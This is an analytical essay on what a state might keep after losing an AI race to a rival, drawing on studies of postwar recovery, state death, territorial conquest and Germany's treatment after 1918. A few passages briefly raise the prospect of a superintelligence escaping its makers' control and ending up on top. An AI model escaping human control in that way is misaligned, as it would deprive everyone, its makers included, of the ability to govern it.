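# What defeated states have kept, and what that says about losing an AI race

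## What would it mean to lose a technology race?

A technology race is a contest in which states or companies try to be first to build a technology they expect to bring wealth or power. The United States and the Soviet Union ran the best-known races of the twentieth century, over nuclear weapons and space flight. Since about 2024, a growing number of American officials and company heads have described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as another race, with China as the rival. Both those who want to run this race and those who want to stop it tend to assume some view of how a winner would treat a loser without arguing for it.

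Ten or thirty years after a rival gained AI that no other country could resist, the losing country's people might be dead, poor, living much as before, or far richer than they are today. The country might keep its government and its army, or neither. No state has lost a race of this kind, so the nearest evidence comes from countries that lost wars, lost empires, fell behind in peacetime or met an enemy with far better weapons.

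The worse people think losing a technology race would be, the more danger they will accept to win it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who find lagging behind a rival unacceptable could tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

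### What a winner would have to gain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis, quotes Bostrom's definition of it as a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States must win, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "robust military superiority". Mateusz interprets all three phrases as referring to the same thing.

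Scenarios for such a lead usually involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might be as far above humans as humans are above fieldmice. In principle, it could cripple a rival's military command through cyberattacks, find the submarines and mobile launchers on which a nuclear deterrent depends, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such schemes, even ones devised by a superintelligence.

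Nobody knows whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz points out that even if it is possible to build AI that would give a superpower such an advantage, the United States may not be able to build it soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz also argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is far from enough, and cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Another example is North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, whose people have hardly any modern technology and have met most attempts at contact with hostility.

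These examples prove less than they seem to. India could easily take North Sentinel if it wanted to, and Mateusz concedes that outsiders have nothing to gain there. The failed wars show that a far stronger state may be unable to get the government it wants without sacrificing more than it is willing to. They don't show that it lacks the means to ruin the weaker country, which is an important difference for the people who live there.

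A decisive AI winner, then, is a state or group that gains a decisive strategic advantage through AI it can control. Control matters because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a superintelligence that escapes its makers might itself end up at the top of the hierarchy. The country that built it would then have lost along with everyone else. The past treatment of defeated states is relevant only if humans are still in charge of the winning side.

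### Three ways to lose

Politicians who warn about losing to China have different disasters in mind. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several of their warnings. Senator Chuck Schumer warns of a decline in which America would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Vice President J. D. Vance warns of a conquest in which Americans could end up "all enslaved" to AI mediated by the People's Republic of China. According to the summary of *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like. It helps to separate three outcomes.

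**Arriving second** means getting the technology after a rival does. The Soviet Union was second to build the atomic bomb, in 1949, and remained a superpower for another four decades. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the order plainly mattered during the Second World War, which would have ended differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the bomb first. Coming second, third or fourth made a much less obvious difference in the Cold War. The harm from arriving second therefore depends on how long the gap lasts and what the leader does during it.

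In AI, rivals have so far caught up quickly because of diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first holder to others by trade, copying, theft or independent work. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Diffusion isn't inevitable, though. Arbel and Tokson grant that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades, because those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that few people possess.

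**Being economically outgrown.** A country could lose because its rival's economy grows so much faster that its own becomes a small share of the world economy, without any war or loss of territory. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has examined whether a leader in AI could outgrow all other countries combined. This would require growth far outside ordinary experience. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress within a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. Sceptics answer that procurement, production and everyday adoption take time, even for brilliant ideas. People in an outgrown country might never feel poorer, and with the winner's medicines and machines they might live better than their parents did, even as their country lost all influence in the world.

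One way to lose is to be **coerced or conquered**, when the winner uses its lead to dictate terms or takes over outright. Arbel and Tokson contend that a country can win a military AI race for good only if it conquers its rival, destroys the rival's ability ever to do AI research again, or threatens annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. The second option would take widespread destruction and constant monitoring. Otherwise, they argue, the rival catches up. They want to show that "winning" is a euphemism, but their argument also describes the worst kind of losing. Mateusz describes milder outcomes, in which a lead would let the United States win a war against China at heavy cost, or drive a harder bargain without being able to dictate the outcome.

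One kind of loss can lead to another. A country with a hundredth of its rival's output will struggle to defend itself if the rival later presses a claim against it. Falling briefly behind might do a country little harm or lose it everything, depending on whether the leader can use the time to make its dominance irreversible, which writers on AI call lock-in.

### What a loser can keep

Three measures cover most of what people care about when a country is defeated. *Welfare* is how long and how well its people live, measured by deaths, nutrition, life expectancy and income per person. *Autonomy* is how far the state still governs itself, which depends on whether it still exists, how much of its territory it holds, who chooses its government, and who controls its army and foreign policy. *Growth* is how its total output changes after the defeat, compared with its own earlier trend and with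 the winner's.

A defeated state can do well on one measure and badly on another. An occupying army may feed people better than their own government did but give them no say in how they are governed. A state may also keep its borders, army and flag while its people go hungry. Even income per person and total output can give different results. If a war kills a tenth of the population and destroys a tenth of the economy, total output falls by a tenth but income per person is unchanged. Deaths should therefore be counted separately, especially since a later economic recovery does not help people who have already starved.

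Each measure also needs a baseline. The loser's later position can be compared with its pre-war level, its pre-war trend or the winner's position, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Suppose two countries have equal and constant populations, and each produces 100 units a year and is growing by 2 per cent a year when they go to war. Thirty years after the war, the loser again produces 100 units. The winner has grown by about 16.5 per cent a year because of AI and produces 9,900.

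| Baseline | Figure for comparison | The loser after thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-war level | 100 | No loss in output or income per person |
| Pre-war trend | 181 | About 45 per cent below |
| Winner's position | 9,900 | About a hundredth of the winner's output |

The loser has kept all of its pre-war income, but its share of world output has dropped from half to a hundredth. Even if it had returned to trend, with 181 units, it would have had less than 2 per cent of the total. The first two rows are a reasonable guide for a family wondering how it will live, but a general, or anyone who cares whether the country can still refuse an order from abroad, has to look at the third. Winners of past wars mostly grew by a few per cent a year, so the gap between them and a recovering loser stayed limited. If one country won an AI race decisively, the gap might not stay limited. Evidence that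 defeated countries regain their old prosperity would then be good news about their welfare but a poor guide to their autonomy.

### The United States and China in late 2026

The best Chinese model that anyone can download is about three months behind the best American model open to the public, according to the newest estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a publicly available closed model had first reached the test score of Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days before 3 December 2026, though laboratories may have reached it sooner with models they keep private. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the performance gap has "closed almost completely", while the research group Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range from four to 14. In a British and American government test of hacking ability in July, the earlier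 Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and top US models averaged 76.2, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The lag may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months, with Chinese laboratories under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. It also puts the computing power produced in 2026 by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute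 gap*, used satellite images to work out that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

The writer Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes, thinks a three-month lead matters little because Chinese laboratories are close enough to follow quickly. In his view, an American superintelligence would bring lasting dominance only if its advantage were "decisive immediately". The opposing view depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI and each generation speeds up the next. A few months might then bring progress that used to take many years. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips, factories and electricity would remain bottlenecks. They think a rival that entered the same cycle a little later would soon catch up.

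The bottleneck could also widen the leader's advantage, however. If AI systems do the research, the number of researchers a country can employ depends on how many chips it has, and by Epoch AI's figures the United States has about seven times as many as China. A lag between released models, measured while humans still direct most of the work, could therefore understate the later gap. Smuggling narrows the difference in chips somewhat. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power through 2025.

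Analysts also disagree about whether China is racing to superintelligence at all. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. As Mateusz relates, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that Beijing meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. In 2025, Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party had stated no clear view on the matter and treated AI as one priority among many, with most interest in specific applications. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar judgement in October 2026. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated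 actors". They also doubt that Washington has raced consistently, because it has often loosened its own controls on chip exports.

Both camps are more confident than the evidence justifies. A government with a secret programme would also say little in public, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. China's small share of computing power can't settle the matter, since a country that wanted to race but couldn't buy the chips would also have a small share. Intentions could change, too. Arbel and Tokson fear that talk of a race will create one, as each side sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more.

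A country can face a decisive AI winner even if it never tried to win decisively itself. Based on current figures for models and chips, China is more likely than the United States to be in that position, so the question of what a loser keeps is at least as pressing for China.

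## Do defeated states usually recover their wealth and keep their independence?

Rich industrial countries that lost a major war have usually returned to their earlier growth path within about 20 years, but poorer countries often haven't. By one count, a quarter of the states that have existed since 1816 have lost their independence, but hardly any have lost it to conquest since 1945. These are averages, and the samples leave out many of the countries that fared worst.

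### The phoenix factor

In *The Costs of Major Wars*, the political scientists Organski and Kugler (1977) studied whether losing a war weakens a country permanently or only temporarily. They used 32 cases from the two world wars, each covering one country in one war, and included winners, losers and neutrals, but only developed countries. They measured a country's power by its national product, the total value of what it produces in a year.

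For each country, they used output from the 19 years before the war to fit a logarithmic trend, which assumes that output grows by the same percentage every year. They projected this trend 20 years ahead to estimate how large the economy would have become without the war, and measured the war's cost as the gap between that projection and actual output.

A gap of this kind converts into years of growth lost, where ln is the natural logarithm:

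years lost = ln(projected output ÷ actual output) ÷ ln(1 + trend growth rate)

If a country's trend growth is 3 per cent a year and its output is 26 per cent below the projection, it has lost about ten years, because its economy is the size that the trend predicted for a decade earlier. With trend growth of 2 per cent, the same shortfall amounts to about 15 years. A country that produces more than the projection has gained years.

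Winners and neutrals ended up close to their pre-war trends. Losers fell behind at first, but then grew faster than before and regained their pre-war standing after 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler named this recovery the phoenix factor. Because the winners had also stayed near their trends, a loser that returned to its own trend regained its power relative to them as well as its prosperity.

The choice of baseline probably makes the recoveries after 1945 look more impressive than they were. For a war that began in 1939, a 19-year base period starts around 1920 and includes the Great Depression, which lowers the trend and makes it easier to return to. Industrial economies in general grew unusually fast in the 1950s and 1960s, so a defeated country could return to its own trend and still be well behind similar countries that had stayed out of the war.

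### Why some countries rebound and others don't

The economist Mancur Olson had a well-known explanation for the losers' fast growth. He argued that when a country stays stable for a long time, it accumulates cartels, trade associations and other interest groups that protect their members at everyone else's expense. In his account, defeat destroys these groups along with the political system that sheltered them. Competition then increases, and the economy grows faster than the winner's, where the old groups remain.

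Kugler and Arbetman (1989), in *Exploring the "Phoenix Factor" with the Collective Goods Perspective*, tested Olson's account of postwar recovery on developed nations and rejected it "somewhat reluctantly". They found that countries recovered faster if the war had destroyed more of their economy, but that the destruction of political structures did not help explain recovery. If this is right, a defeated country can rebound without its conqueror first remaking its institutions.

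Robert Solow's standard model of growth gives a simpler reason why economic destruction might speed up recovery. Bombing destroys machines and buildings faster than it destroys skills. A country with many trained workers and few machines gets a lot of extra output from each new machine, so investment pays well and the economy grows fast until its capital stock returns to normal. Taken at face value, the model implies that poor countries should also rebound after losing their capital.

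Many of them don't. Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues (2013), in *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, examined the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. The most developed belligerents recovered from immense destruction within a generation. Less developed ones regained only part of their pre-war performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty traps. The researchers explain this with an overlapping-generations model, in which people save while they work and live on their savings in old age. Investment depends on what workers can afford to save, and a war can leave a poor population with too little to ever save enough to rebuild.

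Kugler and colleagues also conclude that foreign aid made little difference to whether the most developed countries recovered. In less developed countries it could set off a recovery, and in the least developed it failed unless it was massive and sustained. A rich country's condition before the war seems to have mattered more to its recovery than the winner's aid, which matters for any argument that past losers did well because winners were generous. But a winner can also strip factories, close markets or annex coalfields, and we can't infer from a finding about aid how well a rich country would recover from those.

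The 2013 study groups countries by level of development, not by whether they won, so it can't show whether poor losers do worse than poor winners.

### Are losers worse off than winners?

In *The economic consequences of war* (2022), Chupilkin and Kóczán, two economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), used a much larger sample of almost 400 wars between 1816 and 2014, including civil wars. To extend earlier work on the long-run effects of war, such as Vally Koubi's *War and Economic Performance* (2005), they looked at population, capital and productivity as well as income per person.

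They compared each country that fought with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of countries at peace that matched its income, population and growth before the war. Suppose the best match is 50 per cent country A, 30 per cent country B and 20 per cent country C, and that after the war their incomes stand at 110, 100 and 120. The blend is then at 109. If the country that fought is at 100, the war has lowered its income by nine points. They distrusted projections from a country's own past, because the researcher has to choose how many years to use.

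Where the fighting took place mattered most. In the year after a war on a country's own territory, income per person was more than 7 percentage points below the synthetic control. Countries that fought only abroad lost nothing on average and may have gained. Five years after a war between states on home soil, the shortfall had shrunk to about 2 points, compared with about 10 after a civil war.

Losers did worse than winners overall. Five years after the war, 27 per cent of losers had an income per person significantly below that of their comparators, against 7 per cent of winners. Some of this difference may come from where the wars were fought, because the comparison includes wars fought abroad, after which only 3 per cent of countries had such a shortfall. Some of it also comes from civil wars, where "losing" means that rebels defeated the government. Income per person fell by up to 17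 points after lost civil wars. In wars between states on home soil, it fell by around 7 points for both winners and losers, although only the losers' fall was statistically significant.

EBRD's *The Economics of War and Peace* (2022), a chapter based on the same research, nevertheless reports more severe contractions in countries that lose an interstate war. It adds that stronger economies are more likely to win, so some of the difference would exist even if losing itself did no harm. On this evidence, war on a country's own territory clearly damages its income, but it is much less certain that losing to another state does further damage.

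The same chapter has the least encouraging figures on recovery. It looks at countries whose income per person fell by at least 5 per cent and tests whether they caught up with comparable countries at peace. Only 29 per cent did so within five years, and about a third within ten. Almost half were still behind after 25 years. Japan, often cited as a model of rebuilding, took 15 years, which is within the range that Organski and Kugler gave. Italy grew faster after the Second World War than before it. Iran never caught up after its war with Iraq in the 1980s.

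These numbers mix rich countries with poor ones, winners with losers and interstate wars with civil wars, so they don't refute the phoenix factor. They do show that it is a finding about a small group of countries. Full recovery was more common in countries that had faster growth and better democratic institutions before the war, after shorter, less destructive wars, and where fighting didn't resume. Losers were slightly more likely to avoid renewed fighting: at least 25 years of peace followed 27 per cent of lost wars and 17 per cent of won ones. Among countries that recovered within 25 years, the amount of foreign aid explained about a tenth of the variation in how long recovery took.

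Chupilkin and Kóczán's main estimates of the shortfall after a war are probably too low for long wars. To compare wars of different lengths, they average each war's growth rates and represent it as two typical years, so six years of decline can look like two. When they used cumulative changes instead, the shortfall five years after a war on home soil was 5.5 points larger.

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, tracks total output instead of income per person. It combines the locations of wars since 1870 with economic data for 60 countries. In a country where fighting took place, output fell almost 10 per cent below its pre-war trend about four years after the war began. It was still 5 per cent below after eight years and recovered fully after about 12.

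The 10 per cent fall in output is for a war of average severity, in which casualties equal 2 per cent of the local pre-war population. A few very deadly wars raise that average. In the median interstate war, casualties were 0.26 per cent of the population, and since the estimates scale with casualties, output would fall by a little over 1 per cent. A country that loses a total war should expect losses far above the average.

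In interstate wars, Federle and colleagues found that output fell more sharply in losing countries than in winning ones, whether the fighting was at home or abroad. Prices also rose more in losing countries. Chupilkin and Kóczán found similar falls for winners and losers when the war was fought on their own territory, but they measured income per person, which does not necessarily fall when people die or flee, so the two findings need not conflict. Federle and colleagues followed losers for only eight years from the start of the war, which is too short to show whether they recovered after 15 or 20.

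| Study | Countries and wars | Are losers separate from winners? |
|---|---|---|
| Organski and Kugler | Developed countries, two world wars | Yes |
| Kugler and Arbetman | Developed countries after major wars | Yes |
| Kugler and colleagues | The most severe wars after 1920 | No, the groups are levels of development |
| Chupilkin and Kóczán | Civil and interstate wars, 1816–2014 | Yes, for income up to five years after the war |
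| EBRD | Wars with a fall in income of at least 5 per cent | Not in its figures on recovery times |
| Federle and colleagues | Wars since 1870, data for 60 countries | Yes, for interstate wars, over eight years |

None of these studies follows a large, varied sample of losing states for 20 years, so the claim that losers catch up in the long run still depends mainly on evidence from the industrial countries that fought in the two world wars.

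### How often states die

A country can recover its wealth while under another state's rule. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic study of how often states lose their independence. Fazal (2004), *State Death in the International System*, examined the causes of state death, the formal loss of a state's control over its foreign policy to another state. Knowt's study notes on the article give a total of 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, most of them violent. That count is second-hand, but the order of magnitude is clear.

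Fazal's later book, *State Death*, begins with the more alarming figure that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The two figures are compatible because the 202 include dozens of countries that gained independence in the twentieth century, many of them after 1945. Those countries have had less time to disappear and have existed in a safer period.

The states most at risk were buffers, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Poland is the classic case, since its neighbours partitioned it several times. *Putin is breaking 70 years of norms by invading Ukraine* adds Korea in 1905 and Estonia in 1940. Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival.

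After 1945, violent state death almost stopped. States still disappeared, but mostly by agreement. *what's the difference?* (2022) quotes Fazal's examples of voluntary unions in Germany and Yemen and voluntary break-ups in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. It suggests that North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 was probably an exception.

None of these figures is the chance that a defeated state will die, because the 202 states include many that never lost a major war. If 80 of 200 states suffered a serious defeat and 40 of those then lost their independence, the death rate would be 20 per cent for all states but 50 per cent for defeated ones. The real ratio between the two rates is unknown, but defeat does raise the risk. The political scientist Douglas Lemke collected data since 1810 on "territorial contenders", political groups that hold territory whether or not other countries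 recognise them as states. According to a note on his book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), defeat raises the risk of death for contenders as it does for states. The norm against conquest after 1945 also appears to have lowered death rates more among contenders than among recognised states, so the improvement is not just a result of counting only recognised states.

The record after 1945 also depends on how state death is defined. Fazal's article *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) classes the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States left both countries' borders in place and wanted only to remove their governments. By the same test, Germany and Japan, the best-known cases of recovered wealth, also died temporarily, because they had no independent foreign policy for several years after 1945.

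Even a state that survives may lose some of its self-government. Federle and colleagues found lasting declines in media freedom, judicial independence and electoral fairness in countries where fighting took place, though they didn't separate losers from winners in this analysis.

### Conquest in smaller pieces

Losing a province is far more common than losing a country. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to conquer parts of them remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small area, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and tried to avoid a war over it. Altman's recent book *Taking Territory* also describes how large conquests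 have waned while small, targeted seizures have persisted, according to a notice from Dartmouth's Dickey Center (*Dan Altman*, 2026).

Fazal and Altman disagree about why. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which Woodrow Wilson helped to establish and the United States promoted globally after 1945. *The Return of Conquest?* points out that Wilson supported independence for the Poles but not for the Egyptians or the Indians, and that the United States had by then finished its own expansion across the continent. Altman replies that if states rejected conquest, small seizures should have declined too. They haven't, so states seem to be avoiding aggressive war more than the taking of land. The difference matters for a loser whose enemy is strong enough to take what it wants without much of a fight. A norm against conquest would still give that loser some protection, but reluctance to start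 a major war would give it hardly any.

Ukraine fits neither pattern well. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls Russia's 2022 invasion an outlier because Russia tried to conquer an entire sovereign country. The attempt failed within months. Ukraine kept its government and its foreign policy, so it isn't a case of state death, but Russia occupied much more territory than the small, empty areas typically seized in recent decades. RealClearWorld warns that other powers may be more tempted to wage wars of conquest if Russia keeps this territory, especially if other countries recognise the transfer. Fazal has a similar fear. One war is too little evidence that the trend since 1945 has reversed, but it does show that a nuclear power may still try to conquer a large neighbour.

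The economic damage to Ukraine was also unusually severe. In September 2022, its projected loss of income per person was already among the largest 10 to 20 per cent in two centuries of wars.

### What the averages leave out

Measuring a country's recovery requires figures for its output before and after the war. A state that vanished has no national accounts afterwards, so it tends to drop out of the sample, which creates survivorship bias. Suppose ten states lose wars, their conquerors annex three, and six of the other seven recover. A researcher who studied just the seven survivors would conclude that 86 per cent of losers recover, but only 60 per cent of the ten both recover and keep their independence.

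Federle and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using present-day borders throughout, so they follow the same land even when the state governing it changes. The most severe war in their data took place in Slovenia, because Italy and Austria-Hungary fought some of the bloodiest battles of the First World War along the river Isonzo. No Slovenian state fought in that war, and Austria-Hungary, which lost it, broke up. Federle and colleagues also count Libya as the site of Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire in 1911. Data like these can show how quickly a region became productive again, but not whether the defeated state survived to benefit.

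Other losers are missing from the samples because the usual lists of states cover the nineteenth century outside the West poorly. According to the *HCD codebook v1* (2023), which documents a dataset of wars from 1816 to 1945, switching to a broader list greatly increases the number of non-Western countries. Many of the polities missing from the older lists fought European armies that had far better weapons, and leaving them out makes defeat look milder than it was.

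National product also doesn't measure loss of life. Chupilkin and Kóczán found that productivity was back to its pre-war level about five years after a war on home soil, but the population was still about 4 per cent smaller, and the capital stock about 9 per cent smaller, than in comparable countries. Ten years after the First World War, France, Germany and the United Kingdom all had fewer people than in 1913, while neutral Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain had between 13 and 24 per cent more. Kugler and colleagues, however, found that all belligerents eventually made up their population losses. Here too, the findings probably differ because the baselines do, since a population can return to its own earlier path and still be smaller than that of a neighbour that never fought.

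Survivors can suffer losses that barely show up in national output. The EBRD cites research on Austrians and Germans who were ten years old during the Second World War. They received less schooling than Swiss and Swedish people of the same age, and because of this they still earned noticeably less some 40 years later, long after their countries had become rich. Federle and colleagues point out that output can even rise while people's lives get worse, because a government at war puts more people to work making weapons.

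Finally, the cases are far from independent. The losers of 1945 faced the same coalition, were occupied in the same years and rebuilt during the same worldwide boom, so if one did well, the others were more likely to do well too. By a standard statistical correction, when cases come in groups of *m* and any two in the same group have a correlation of *r*, *n* cases carry about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If Organski and Kugler's 32 cases divided evenly between the two wars and *r* were 0.5, they would be equivalent to fewer than four independent cases. Even if *r* were 0.2, they would be equivalent to only eight, and some of the 32 are winners and neutrals.

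Larger datasets help with this, but less than their size suggests. The economist João Monteiro (2025) remarked in *Discussion of "The Price of War"* that most of what economists understand about the cost of war comes from the Second World War or from Britain and the United States. He sees the new dataset as a way to correct that bias towards rich countries. Federle and colleagues checked that their main results hold without the two world wars, but they reported that check for countries at war in general, not for the comparison between winners and losers. Their estimate of the cost of losing could therefore still depend heavily on the countries defeated in 1918 and 1945.

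## What did Germany and its allies keep after 1918?

The First World War ended in the autumn of 1918 with the defeat of Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria. Germany lost about an eighth of its territory and a tenth of its people, but it kept most of its industry and still chose its own government. By 1939 it was strong enough to start another world war. Among its allies, Austria-Hungary broke up, Hungary lost most of its land, and Turkish nationalists rejected the winners' treaty and fought for a better one.

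Germany did not surrender unconditionally in 1918. *Economics of the World Wars* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2008) contrasts the ceasefire and punitive treaty that ended the first war with 1945, when the Allies crushed the aggressors and tried their surviving leaders. After 1918 the winners occupied only the western edge of Germany, so they depended on a German government to disarm its army and tax its people to pay reparations.

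### The terms of Versailles

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles in June 1919. Its largest losses of land were Alsace-Lorraine, which it had annexed from France in 1871, and eastern provinces that went to the new Polish state. Cox (2013), in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, quotes an estimate that Germany lost a fifth of its rye land and about an eighth of its rural productive capacity in the settlement.

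| | Terms | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Land and people | Loss of about 13 per cent of German territory in Europe, 10 per cent of the population and all colonies | Germany seized most of the European land again in 1939 and 1940 |
| Army | At most 100,000 men, with no conscription, tanks, air force or submarines | Germany evaded the limits secretly in the 1920s and openly from 1935 |
| Rhineland | Allied occupation for up to 15 years, and a permanent ban on German troops | The occupiers left in June 1930, and German troops returned in March 1936 |
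| Reparations | 132 billion gold marks, fixed in 1921 | Germany paid about 20.6 billion and stopped in 1931 |

### A bill that nobody expected to collect

Reparations were meant to compensate the winners for damage to civilians. The total of 132 billion gold marks, about 33 billion dollars at the time, covered all the defeated powers together, but only Germany could pay much. The historian Sally Marks (1978), in *The Myths of Reparations*, shows that the winners divided the debt into three series of bonds and took only two of them seriously:

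- **A bonds**, 12 billion marks, were the unpaid part of an interim bill of 20 billion.
- **B bonds**, 38 billion, made up the rest of what Allied experts thought Germany could pay.
- **C bonds**, the remaining 82 billion, existed to persuade voters in the winning countries that Germany still owed the full amount.

The real demand was therefore 50 billion marks. In *Reparations Reconsidered*, Marks adds that David Felix, a historian who attacked much of her earlier work, accepted this reading. The bonds carried 5 per cent interest, and Germany was to pay another 1 per cent a year to retire the principal. On 50 billion marks, that came to 3 billion a year for about 37 years. The same terms on 132 billion would have cost almost 8 billion a year.

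The fiction that Germany would pay the C bonds did some harm. Germany remained legally liable for them, so its leaders could reasonably fear that the winners would ask for more if the country prospered. In January 1923 Britain proposed cancelling the bonds openly, as part of a plan that would in practice have ended reparations. By Marks's account, no politician in France, Belgium or Italy could have accepted that plan and stayed in office.

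### What Germany paid, and with whose money

About 7.6 billion of the 20.6 billion marks came before May 1921, mostly as credit for state property such as the railways in lost provinces. Germany then paid a billion marks in cash in the summer of 1921, while Allied troops held its western customs posts and the area around Düsseldorf. After the Allies returned the customs posts, cash payments nearly stopped. Germany paid about 435 million marks in cash in 1922, when a little over 3 billion had originally been due, and delivered only part of the coal and timber it owed.

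In January 1923, after Germany had missed its coal quota for the 34th time in 36 months, France and Belgium sent troops into the Ruhr, the centre of German coal and steel production. The German government called for passive resistance and printed money to pay for it, which turned already severe inflation into hyperinflation. Savers lost almost everything, but the government could pay off its domestic war debt in worthless currency. The occupation yielded nearly 900 million gold marks after expenses, and Marks considers British claims that it was unprofitable misleading.

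France could not sustain the occupation of the Ruhr because the franc was falling, Britain opposed the occupation, and the French government needed loans from American bankers. The Dawes Plan of 1924 gave Germany a large foreign loan and a gentler schedule of reparations payments, which started at 1 billion marks a year and rose to 2.5 billion in the fifth year. J. P. Morgan, the bank whose support the loan required, insisted on conditions that made it almost impossible to punish a future default. The last French and Belgian troops left the Ruhr in August 1925.

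Germany met its obligations under the Dawes Plan almost in full because foreigners lent it the money. A committee of bankers calculated in 1931 that Germany's foreign debts had grown by 18.2 billion marks more than its foreign assets between 1924 and 1930. Germany paid 10.3 billion marks in reparations over the same years, so its net borrowing was enough to cover every payment and leave almost 8 billion for other purposes.

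The Young Plan of 1929 lowered Germany's reparations payments again and spread them over 59 years, with only 660 million marks a year due unconditionally. During the financial crisis of 1931, US President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year halt to all debt payments between governments. At a conference in Lausanne in 1932, the creditors agreed to accept a final 3 billion marks, but they never ratified the agreement and Germany never paid. In 1933, Hitler's government defaulted on dollar bonds with 840 million dollars outstanding. In 1953, Germany finally agreed to repay part of its old debts, on much milder terms.

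*American "Reparations" to Germans, 1919-33* (Schuker 1988) adds up the money that flowed into and out of Germany. Between 1919 and 1931, Germany received foreign capital worth 5.3 per cent of its national income. Even after subtracting reparations and allowing generously for German money that returned disguised as foreign capital, Schuker finds a net inflow of at least 2.1 per cent. Part of the inflow came from foreigners who bought marks before the hyperinflation, hoping to profit from the currency's recovery rather than to help a defeated enemy. Their losses paid for a higher standard of living than German productivity could have supported.

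### Hunger and recovery

Financial accounts don't record whether German children had enough to eat. Before the war, Germany imported a quarter of its food, and the British naval blockade cut off most of these imports. The Allies kept the blockade for eight months after the armistice, until July 1919, to prevent rearmament and make Germany accept their peace terms. The first American food shipments reached Germany only in March 1919. German officials blamed the blockade for 763,000 civilian deaths, but historians have never agreed on a figure.

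Because the death counts are disputed, Cox used children's growth instead. School doctors and trained teachers had measured pupils across Germany every year from 1914 to 1924, except 1915. The surviving records consist of 2,426 group averages, based on 590,088 individual measurements of pupils aged 6 to 20. Cox sorted the pupils into working, middle and upper classes by type of school, then used a regression to compare heights and weights in each year with those of 1914, holding age, sex, region and social class constant.

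Children in 1918 were on average 1.8 centimetres shorter than children of the same age in 1914, and in 1919 they weighed 0.57 kilograms less. Working-class children suffered most, probably because richer families could buy food on the black market. They also recovered fastest, and by 1923 they were taller than working-class children had been before the war. Upper-class and middle-class children were still slightly shorter in 1924 than their pre-war counterparts.

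Cox credits foreign food aid for much of this recovery. Herbert Hoover, then in charge of American relief in Europe, got around a ban by Congress on using its main relief fund to feed enemy civilians. From February 1920, an American Quaker organisation served an extra daily meal of about 700 calories to children whom doctors had found badly malnourished. At its peak in 1922, the programme fed just over a million children in a day.

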